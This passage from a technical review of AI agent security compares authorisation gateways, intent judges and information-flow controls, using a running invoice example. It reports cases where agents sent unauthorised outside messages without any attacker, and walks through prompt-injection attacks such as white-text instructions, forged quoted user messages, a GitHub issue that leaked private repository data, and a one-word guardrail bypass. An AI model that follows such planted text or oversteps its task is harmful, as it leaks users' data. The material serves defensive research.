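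They then regraded the runs using only what the agents had done and what the task authorised. Of 70 results that the old grader had labelled attacks or attempted attacks, 58 were ordinary, authorised work. Three transfers of protected data and one unauthorised message remained. The 10,200 recorded runs amounted to 180 distinct requests built on 15 distinct test situations, because the models always gave the same output for the same input. The attack texts that the researchers had planned to take from other benchmarks never reached the models. No working defence reached them either, so the runs could not show whether a defence helped.

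Another 84 of the 180 requests produced output that the test system could not interpret, including all 45 for one model. Ahmed and Abbas do not count these as resistance. Doing so would have made that model look the safest of the four.

The paper's main test, which is easy to apply elsewhere, keeps the record of the agent's behaviour fixed, changes only the label of the experimental condition, and grades the record again. If the grade changes, the label is influencing the grader. The paper also provides a seven-part checklist that runs from the intended attack, through the exact text the model received and the actions it took, to the number of distinct cases. The models had at most eight billion parameters, so the surviving attacks are weak evidence about current agents, but the checklist applies to any agent. Under the checklist, the gateway's first test would have eight distinct cases,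 one for each scenario, despite its roughly 600 model runs.

### Policies written from the user's own words

The gateway in *aiAuthZ* applies rules that an administrator wrote for Ruth's role, so it has no record that today's task is an invoice check. In Progent, an earlier research system, a language model reads the user's request before any tool runs and writes a list of permitted tools and arguments, which a separate program enforces. Ruth's request mentions Tom, so the list would allow mail to Tom. White text that the agent reads later cannot change the list, provided that the model writing it reads only Ruth's words.

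*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this condition fails in long sessions. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the host application asks a model to summarise it and continues from the summary. All 1,108 automatic summaries recorded in the study, from Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, entered the conversation as user messages. A policy writer that takes its instructions from the latest user message would therefore be following text that a model wrote, partly from documents an attacker may have supplied.

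The clearest experiment resembles Ruth's case. A user states the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which gives a different account number as plain information. The agent summarises the notice, and the user then asks it to pay the rent. Policies written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with a newer one. Policies written from the user's own words never allowed this. Under the policies written from the summary, an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

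Better summaries do not solve this. The newer models flagged planted instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they seldom flagged an account number that looked like ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any checker that reads only text:

*p*(genuine) − *p*(forged) ≤ *d*

Here *p*(genuine) is the probability that the checker accepts a value, such as an account number, from a record written by a legitimate source, and *p*(forged) is the probability that it accepts one from a record written by the attacker. The distance *d* measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 if their distributions are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If *d* is 0.1 and the checker accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If Brightwell's false invoice is just like a real one, *d* is 0,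 and the checker accepts both equally often.

The proposed remedy keeps the user's words separate from everything else. The system attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and keeps the original messages unchanged whenever it summarises the conversation. A gate checks the tags, order and number of messages before passing them to the policy writer. If anything is missing or altered, the resulting policy permits no action. Without the count, an attacker could drop a later message in which the user cancelled the request. The agent still works from the summary.

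In 40 attacked runs, seven of the attacker's actions succeeded without this gate, and none succeeded with it as long as the agent read the summary. Most of these runs used older GPT-4o models, but the protection does not depend on the model, because the attacker's text never reaches the policy writer. OpenAI has made a similar change in Codex, so that its reviewer no longer attributes summaries to the user. A filter that Fei and colleagues built on that rule worked within a single process, but it accepted old messages that an attacker replayed through a file the agent could write to.

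The proof does not settle the case where Ruth asks the assistant to pay the invoices and leaves it to take the account numbers from the documents. A record of her words then cannot be used to tell a real number from a false one. The company has to authenticate the source of the number, for instance by accepting account numbers only from the supplier database. That rule would also protect Tom if the payment system enforced it, because the false line in his summary could no longer change where the money goes.

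### Judging whether a call fits the intent

Some engineers want policy to also check whether each call still serves the user's purpose. The authorisation company Permit argues for this in *Uber Just Published the Agent Identity Blueprint*. It welcomes Uber's actor chains but considers them a minimum, because even a short-lived token can permit a harmful action before it expires. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise tickets, and after reading a poisoned ticket the agent starts sending employee details to an outside address. Permit would have the policy detect that the agent's activity no longer matches its assignment. Permit sells a gateway for this purpose, but its argument does not depend on the product.

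*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that, besides the difficulty of listing a task's permissions in advance, many decisions depend on what an action means in context. For example, whether an agent can safely delete all the temporary files in a project depends on how the user works, which no list of forbidden commands can capture.

The objection is that something has to judge the meaning, and the obvious candidate is another language model, which has the same weaknesses that made a gate necessary. Designers have tried to limit the damage a wrong judgement can do. In *MetaPermit* (2026), the model only chooses values for fixed fields, such as whether a call's arguments are "aligned" or "misaligned" with the request, and ordinary rules then make the decision. Two of the fields, which record whether the user wants an action and how clear the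 request is, depend only on the user's words, so a document cannot influence them.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) separates what the user said, what a model took it to mean, and the part of that meaning that the company's fixed policy permits. Only the last gives the agent authority. This answers much of the objection, because if the judgement of intent can only remove permissions, a mistaken judge can block Ruth's work or miss an attack, but it can't give the assistant access that the fixed rules deny.

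A miss still matters when an attack stays within the policy, because the judge is then the only remaining check. In the message to Tom, both the tool and the recipient fit the request, so the judge would have to find the false line by repeating the comparison with the supplier database.

A judge's accuracy also depends heavily on the evidence it receives. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 current language models as automatic approvers of tool calls. The models caught 30% of attacks when given only the agent's own description of a call, and 98% when a gateway outside the agent's control wrote the description from the call itself. In one example, the agent truthfully reported an email to the user's boss but omitted a blind copy to the attacker. All 15 models approved the call when given the agent's description and refused it when given the gateway's.

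The approvers also refused 16% of harmless calls, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those cases, the rate was 2%. Kodathala, who also wrote the earlier gateway paper, designed the new system to establish what a person has approved as well as who is asking. The gateway shows the exact call, the user's phone signs a hash of it, and the gateway runs only the call it stored. An approval step cannot stop actions that the policy allows without asking for approval.

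Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that better judges will not solve the problem. Suppose an email says that the department head has approved a refund. If that is true, the agent should act on it, but if it is false, acting on it completes the attack. An agent that can't verify the claim receives the same text in both cases, so any policy must treat them alike and can block more false approvals only by also blocking more real ones.

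The proof applies only where such unverifiable pairs exist, and each fact the agent can verify removes some of them. A signature from the department head or a phone call would settle the refund case. Like the result for summaries, this supports verifying facts over better reading of text.

Their experiments also show that filters do poorly when an attack looks like normal business. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In one email of each pair, that clause claimed that the user had already authorised the assistant to reply. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

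Agents misjudged the limits of an assignment even without an attacker. When an email thread contained both a task the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user had not authorised, GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of 100 scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Adding a sentence saying that outside messages needed the user's approval reduced both rates to zero. It reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%, so an instruction that works for one model may not be enough for another.

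### When the attack comes through the user

All the proposals so far trust the user's own instruction. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt told Claude to collect login credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs.

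Every check based on the user's words would have passed. The message came from the employee's own client, so it would have carried a valid signature. Fei and colleagues count whatever a user pastes as the user's own words, so a policy written from those words could include the outside address. A judge comparing the call with the request would have found that they matched. According to *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), when an authenticated user gives an instruction that breaks the organisation's rules, the check on its source succeeds, and only the check against the permitted task can fail.

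Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in this situation. Network controls would have blocked the transmission whatever the user intended, and limits on file access would have kept the credentials out of reach. The company adds that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. The rule against outside mail in Ruth's policy works similarly, because it applies to every run of the accounts assistant, whatever anyone asks. A company that lets users' instructions set the agent's permissions therefore still needs some rules that no user can override.

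### How well current models resist

How often these checks are needed depends on how often planted text misleads the model. Published figures vary widely, mainly because some tests use a fixed set of attacks and others let the attacker try again.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's agent benchmark, one attempt | About 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same benchmark, after 100 adaptive attempts | 5–6% |
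| Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash | AgentDojo banking tasks, 20 pairings of a task and an attack each | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Emails written once, each claiming authority | 0.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Emails that an attacking model rewrote up to 15 times, in three parallel attempts | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | The best emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no further changes | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | The same emails | 92.6% |

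The first two rows come from Anthropic, the third from *aiAuthZ* and the rest from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. Anthropic has released newer models since Opus 4.7, so Opus 4.7's rates may no longer be the best available.

In the most successful attacks, the attacking model invented an earlier message from the user and placed it in the quoted part of an email thread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had identified the original email as an injection, but it treated the invented quotation as the user's own instruction. The attacker only had to make the assistant send a reply, and it had the assistant's system prompt and feedback after every attempt. A fraudulent supplier would usually have neither the prompt nor the feedback. But the emails also worked on models the attacker had never tried, so a supplier could develop an invoice against a public model and send it once.

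Resistance also varies with how much other text is in the model's input. *aiAuthZ* describes a test that buried one malicious instruction in a growing log of harmless entries. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused the instruction at 500 tokens but followed it at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000. GPT-5 mini refused it at every length. Forty invoices could easily be that long.

A model can also resist an attack and still not complete the user's task. When attacked in the banking tasks, Claude Fable 5 completed none of the attacker's goals and none of the user's, with or without the gateway. If Ruth's assistant reacted the same way, Brightwell could not redirect a payment, but one line of white text could stop the November check.

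## Whether checks on single requests can stop leaks across several

Two calls can leak data together even when a policy is right to allow each one. Suppose Ruth's company relaxes its ban on outside mail so that the assistant can write to approved suppliers. Ruth asks it to compare a Brightwell invoice with the agreed price and to query any overcharge with Brightwell. The assistant must look up the price in a database that holds every supplier's prices, then send a message to `billing@brightwell.example`. The policy permits both calls. But the invoice also contains an instruction, in white text, to mention what the company pays Brightwell's competitors, so the assistant looks up their prices too and includes them in the message.

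A rule that checks one call at a time cannot distinguish this kind of leak from honest work. The figure in the message "the price we have on record is £12.90" could come from Brightwell's own row of the database or from a competitor's. The tool, recipient and text are the same in both cases, so a rule that sees only the call must allow both messages or refuse both. A filter could search for competitors' prices, but it would miss "another supplier charges a tenth less", which contains no price. The intersection rule doesn't help either, because Ruth is allowed both to read the prices and to write to Brightwell. The company relies on her judgement not to pass competitors' prices on, and giving the assistant her permissions does not give it that judgement.

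Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this "permission laundering" in *ChainCaps*. In their example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. Each call is permitted, and the leak can happen without anyone attacking the agent. They cite ChainFuzzer, a testing tool whose developers reported 365 multi-tool vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 real agent applications.

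### The GitHub leak and what followed

In May 2025 two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such a leak with GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, some public and some private, and anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the attack:

1. The attacker files an issue containing planted instructions on a user's public repository, a Pac-Man game.
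2. The user asks Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to look at the open issues.
3. The agent reads the issue, follows it and reads the user's private repositories.
4. The agent opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. It contains the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

The user's own access covered every step. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each call by default, but the researchers point out that many users choose "Always Allow". They found no fault in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a note on the case by the developer Simon Willison, describes a "lethal trifecta" of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

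Invariant Labs, which sells monitoring tools for agents, proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. This rule compares calls with each other, so it would have stopped the leak. It would also stop an agent from copying a function between two private repositories of the same owner.

GitHub has since added several defences. In August 2025, its hosted server began scanning calls that write to public repositories and blocking those that contain an exposed secret (GitHub, 2025). This can detect a pasted password, but not other private data such as a salary. In December, GitHub (2025) turned on content sanitising by default and added an optional lockdown mode, which shows the agent only issues and comments from users with push access, meaning permission to change the code. Lockdown would have hidden the attacker's issue, but it also hides bug reports from ordinary users. Positive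 Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) later reported that, where several people shared one server, lockdown mode checked access for all of them with the first user's credentials.

The same kind of leak appeared again in July 2026 in another GitHub product, Agentic Workflows, which runs an agent when something happens in a repository. Levi reported in *GitLost* that a crafted issue in a public repository was enough to extract private data from the same organisation. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the agent had permission to read the issue, read other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers got past them by adding the word "Additionally".

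GitHub's Agentic Workflows can now filter what an agent reads by how much the repository's maintainers trust the person who wrote it. For public repositories, the default threshold admits content from owners, members and collaborators. But according to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, the system labels and tracks data from private repositories but does not yet stop it from reaching an unauthorised destination. The filter therefore makes an agent less likely to read planted text. If some still gets through, for instance from a collaborator's stolen account, the agent can publish private data wherever its permissions allow.

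### Labels that follow the data

The missing half is information-flow control, which checks data as well as callers. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how it works for agents. Each piece of data carries two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read it, and the integrity label lists who could have written it. When a program combines two pieces, *A* and *B*, the result gets

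*readers* = *readers of A* ∩ *readers of B*

*writers* = *writers of A* ∪ *writers of B*

For Ruth's price query, the labels might be these:

| Data | Who may read it | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Brightwell's invoice | Ruth, Tom, Brightwell | Brightwell |
| All suppliers' prices | Ruth, Tom | Purchasing staff |
| Anything the assistant writes after reading both | Ruth, Tom | Brightwell, purchasing staff |

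A message to Brightwell fails the check because Brightwell is not among the readers. The wording makes no difference, so a paraphrase fails too.

The last row follows from the fact that nobody can reliably trace which parts of a language model's input shaped a sentence of its output. A cautious system therefore gives the output the combined label of everything the model has read. *SPA* (2026) calls this the context label. As the session goes on, the list of permitted readers can only shrink and the list of possible writers can only grow.

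This also catches leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to learn the figures, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex is permitted to read its replies, so it can't answer Marco without a person's approval. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the agent could have answered him without approval.

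The drawback is that the honest query to Brightwell also fails if the assistant has read the whole price list. If the database labels each row separately and the assistant looks up only Brightwell's, the assistant can send the query, because Brightwell is allowed to see its own price. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that finds the messages that influenced a model's answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so that the answer gets a less restrictive label.

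Integrity labels are more restrictive in practice. Under the first of the two basic policies that Costa and colleagues describe, an agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision. Brightwell wrote the invoice, so after reading it the assistant could not email anyone, including Tom.

### Handling data without reading it

One way round this is to let the agent pass data along without seeing it. The agent receives an opaque handle, such as `#invoice_1`, in place of the text and uses it as an argument in a later call. A separate program substitutes the real text when it makes the call.

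CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds the whole agent this way. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where a step requires understanding text, a second, quarantined model reads the text and returns a value.
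4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of its sources and its permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call.

For the price query, the planning model might write this:

```python
invoice = documents_read("invoices/2026-11/0417.pdf")
agreed = suppliers_price("Brightwell")
letter = ask_quarantined("Query any overcharge", invoice, agreed)
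mail_send(to="billing@brightwell.example", body=letter)
```

White text on the invoice can affect the wording of `letter`, but it can't add a line to the program that looks up competitors, because the program was complete before anything opened the invoice. If the program had fetched the whole price list, the records attached to `letter` would exclude Brightwell as a reader, and a policy could block the message.

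The false line in Tom's summary is harder to prevent. The quarantined model would still write it, and a policy that blocked any text derived from an untrusted source would block every summary of an invoice. CaMeL's guarantees also depend on policies that somebody has to write for each tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features inherited from Python, such as exceptions that change the order of execution, make it difficult to prove in advance where data will go.

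Fides, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. When a tool returns data that would make the context label more restrictive, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can ask a quarantined model about the contents and limit the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a company may decide to let it influence later actions. Ruth's assistant could learn that an invoice exceeds the agreed price without reading any of Brightwell's text.

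The tests of Fides used GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. The basic agent in the table reads every result directly. The completion rates are averages over the benchmark's four simulated environments, measured without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks, no label checks | Successful attacks, label checks | Tasks completed, no label checks | Tasks completed, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
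| Basic | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| Fides | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

Label checks stopped every attack on either agent, but the basic agent then completed half as many tasks. Fides recovered some of that loss, and its lead over the basic agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with OpenAI's stronger o1 model. Both models are old, and current ones would probably handle variables better. The finding that no attacks succeeded needs more caution, because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The labels therefore matched the attacks exactly, whereas a company would have to guess which fields an attacker might reach.

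Fides also covers only data that moves directly. Suppose the assistant writes to Brightwell only when a competitor is cheaper. Even if the message contains no price, Brightwell can infer from its arrival that a competitor is cheaper. Costa and colleagues exclude such indirect flows because preventing them would require forbidding almost any outside action after the agent has read something confidential.

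### Budgets for destinations

ChainCaps attaches a budget to each value instead of a list of readers. The budget is the set of places the value may still go, such as one folder or one web address. When a tool produces an output from several inputs, the output's budget is

*B*(*output*) = *B*(*tool*) ∩ *B*(*input* 1) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*input k*)

where *B*(*tool*) is the widest budget that the tool may pass on. If the price list may go to Tom's mailbox and the accounts folder, and a public exchange rate may go anywhere, a summary of both may go only to Tom's mailbox and the accounts folder. Translating or reformatting the summary can't add a destination. Jiang and colleagues prove that, unless somebody grants an exception, a call goes ahead only if every source that contributed to it allowed that destination from the start. The software also keeps a budget for the model's whole context, on the same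 reasoning as the context label.

ChainCaps runs as a proxy between agents and MCP servers and requires no changes to either. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks with five models. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded from between 25% and 68%, depending on the model, to at most 4.8%, and the agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used routes the proxy can't observe, such as a script the agent wrote for later execution.

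These results depend on the manifests, the files that describe each tool's sources and destinations. In a separate comparison, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the manifests, but with naive manifests it blocked only 27.3% and the agents completed only half of the harmless tasks. In a set of harder scenarios, ChainCaps wrongly refused 45% of harmless work. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced this to 20%.

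Jiang and colleagues also report that ChainCaps blocked several times as many recorded attacks as a simplified model of Fides that used one label per value. This is weak evidence about the full Fides system.

### Eight conditions, enforced in two places

Ting Liu's benchmark, *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tests checks on single calls, session budgets and handles against each other. It starts from eight invariants, conditions that must hold for every action whatever the model outputs:

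1. Text grants no authority. A tool's description can't create a permission.
2. Approval doesn't replace permission. A user's "yes" can't authorise a call that no grant covers.
3. The check applies to the real resource, as a trusted component resolves it, and not to the caller's description of it.
4. A permission belongs to a particular caller, although an owner can delegate access.
5. A grant covers a specific tool, scope and resource, and ends when it expires or somebody revokes it.
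6. Data passes through a handle only if the handle is live, belongs to the caller, and points to data of a kind that the destination accepts.
7. Each refusal produces a record of that attempt, with the reason.
8. Each request carries the protocol details it needs, and an approval works once, for the request it was given for.

Liu enforced these conditions in two ways. Liu's own system, HCP, enforces all of them in one central program. The alternative splits them between a gateway, which identifies the caller and checks approvals, and the service, which checks the resource, the grant and any transfer. A script attempted 18 violations and 25 legitimate tasks under each arrangement and under three weaker arrangements.

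| Arrangement | Violations that succeeded, of 18 | Legitimate tasks completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No check on what a call may do | 18 | 25 |
| Text scanning, ownership checks and a user who approves every prompt | 11 | 24 |
| The same, with a user who declines every high-risk prompt | 3 | 14 |
| All eight conditions, central | 0 | 25 |
| All eight conditions, split | 0 | 25 |

The test for one further violation in the third row was inconclusive because the blanket refusals also blocked its set-up. The task that failed in the second row was a read on another user's behalf, which the ownership check refused because the caller did not own the note. A document server would make the same mistake if it refused Ruth a colleague's invoice that she is allowed to read.

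Liu wrote the conditions, the violations and both implementations, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that the software does what Liu specified. The agreement between the last two rows is more useful because it shows that where engineers put the checks made no difference to security here, provided that every check was present.

Liu also tested 16 variants of HCP, each with one check removed. Removing the check that a grant matches the call let six more violations succeed. Removing any of several other checks, including the one on the real resource, let no more succeed. But removing the real-resource check did allow an unauthorised read in a separate test, so the 18 violations do not test every condition.

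### Live models

A script always attempts the attack but a model may not, so Liu ran 24 AgentDojo tasks with GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both versions of the checks had the same grants, which covered every reading tool and exactly the changes that the benchmark's solution makes.

GPT-6.1 Sol read the planted text in 141 of 144 attacked sessions but never attempted the attacker's goal, so the checks had nothing to block. Without checks, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed four attacks: it transferred money to the attacker, posted a secret on a web page, removed a user from a workspace and sent a colleague a phishing link. With checks, it again tried to serve the attacker, but they blocked every such call, seven under the split version and three under HCP. The result changed on only 3 of the 24 tasks, so the difference in completed attacks is not statistically significant.

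The grants also interfered with legitimate work, even though they came from a known correct solution. The two versions refused 40 calls that did not serve the attacker, usually because a date, title, city or channel name differed from that solution. In 13 sessions, the user's task failed with the checks but succeeded in the matching session without them.

Liu then gave 24 new tasks to three smaller models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, and let the attacker revise its text once after a failure. None attempted the attacker's goal in 209 conclusive cases, with or without checks. On tasks without an attack, the models succeeded in 68 of 69 sessions without checks, 60 of 68 with the split version and 59 of 67 with HCP. For these models and attacks, the checks reduced success on ordinary tasks by about a tenth and had no measurable security benefit.

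Liu replayed 3,299 recorded calls, including 241 refused changes, to check whether the refusals were due only to differences in format. Allowing for different date formats, city names and capital letters would have reversed none of them. Of the 241 refused changes, 219 differed in substance from the reference solution, 15 used a tool that the solution never used, six were unclear and one was equivalent. Approving all 241 would have let four attacks through. However, the user might not have objected to every change that differed from the reference. For example, a meeting at three o'clock instead of four may be a mistake or a sensible choice.

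### Grants, session budgets and handles

None of these attacks tests the leak to Brightwell, in which every call has a grant. To test that kind of leak, Liu ran prescribed sequences of calls on real MCP servers, ChainCaps's own and Microsoft's Playwright browser server, in 132 conditions on an isolated network. "Per-call grants" in the table covers both versions of the checks. The session budget restricts a session once it has read something sensitive. ChainCaps gave the same results as the session budget in every row where Liu tested ChainCaps. With handles, a sensitive read returns only a handle, or the data moves through a controlled transfer.

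| Sequence | Per-call grants | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a secret to a permitted private file | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Read a secret, then copy it to a forbidden destination | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a secret that the agent already has as text | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
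| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |
| Write to a file without a grant | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The first two rows are legitimate work and the rest are violations. Per-call grants stopped only the write that had no grant, so they would not protect the competitors' prices.

The session budget stopped the leaks by refusing any outside message after a sensitive read, whatever the message contained. It therefore caught the secret that the agent already had as text, but it also refused the unrelated note. Under this rule, Ruth's assistant could not tell Brightwell that the office closes on Friday if it had looked at the price list that morning. When Liu added ChainCaps's core to the split version of the checks, the combination also refused a harmless partner meeting summary because the session had read a calendar.

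Handles let the unrelated work continue because the model never read the secret. They fail once the text enters the model's input by another route, for example when Ruth pastes it into her request. In the strictest form, a sensitive read returns only a handle. This blocked even legitimate displays of a confidential note, so Ruth's assistant could not show her the price list.

The checks add little delay. Copying a file through the real server took 2.28 milliseconds without checks, and HCP added 0.26 and 0.31 milliseconds in two rounds of measurement. The split version added at most 0.1 milliseconds. GPT-6.1 Sol typically took 4.6 seconds per request in the live runs, so no user would notice either delay. ChainCaps added more than 7 milliseconds in Liu's test but 0.13 per call in Jiang and colleagues' test. The two figures are not comparable because Liu's includes ChainCaps's own analysis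 inside the server. Memory use matters more for HCP, which kept every task and log entry and grew by 7.7 megabytes over 1,000 tasks, compared with 0.7 for the split version.

A company can use both methods in one task. Handles suit steps that a program can carry out, such as comparing an invoice total with an agreed price. If Ruth asks why Brightwell's terms are worse than a competitor's, a model has to read both, and its answer needs a budget. The company can limit the effect on other work by ending that session and writing to Brightwell from a new one that has read only Brightwell's row. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) supports this approach. Its analysis of more than 9,000 abstract tasks found that giving the sensitive tool calls to particular agents could reduce the work lost to label checks. Data passed from one session to the next must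 keep its labels, or the handover becomes another way to get around permissions.

Some messages will still need an exception. Microsoft's sample policy prompts the user only when a message influenced by untrusted data would reach someone who could not read its sources, and the prompt identifies those people. Ruth would get fewer prompts than if she had to approve every message, and she would have more reason to read them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) leaves the decision to a checker that compares the outgoing text with every record the agent may have drawn on, so it can detect a paraphrase. This would let the harmless note about Friday through, but the company would again depend on the checker's judgement.

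### The source of the labels

The secret with a missing or wrong label leaked under every arrangement that Liu tested. Liu's guarantees assume that the host program, the identity system and the approval channel can be trusted, and that each tool's adapter correctly reports which resource it will open, what the tool does and what kind of data it accepts. A malicious adapter running inside HCP could change HCP's records. Like a gateway's rules, the guarantees cover only the routes that the software controls. The log is held in memory and is lost if the program stops.

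MCP has little built-in support for labels. Clients must treat its existing tool annotations as untrusted hints by default, and a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations was still a draft in March (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Microsoft's engineers instead put labels in the protocol's general metadata fields. They worked with GitHub to add these labels to GitHub's MCP server, which marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. An agent that enforced these labels would have blocked the 2025 pull request. Users have to switch the feature on, and support in GitHub's command-line agent is experimental and does not yet extend to other MCP servers.

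When a server supplies no labels, Microsoft's engineers suggest cautious defaults, such as treating a tool's results as private if the tool requires a login. Ruth's document store and supplier database both require a login, so Brightwell's own invoice would count as private, and the assistant could not quote it back to Brightwell without a person's approval.
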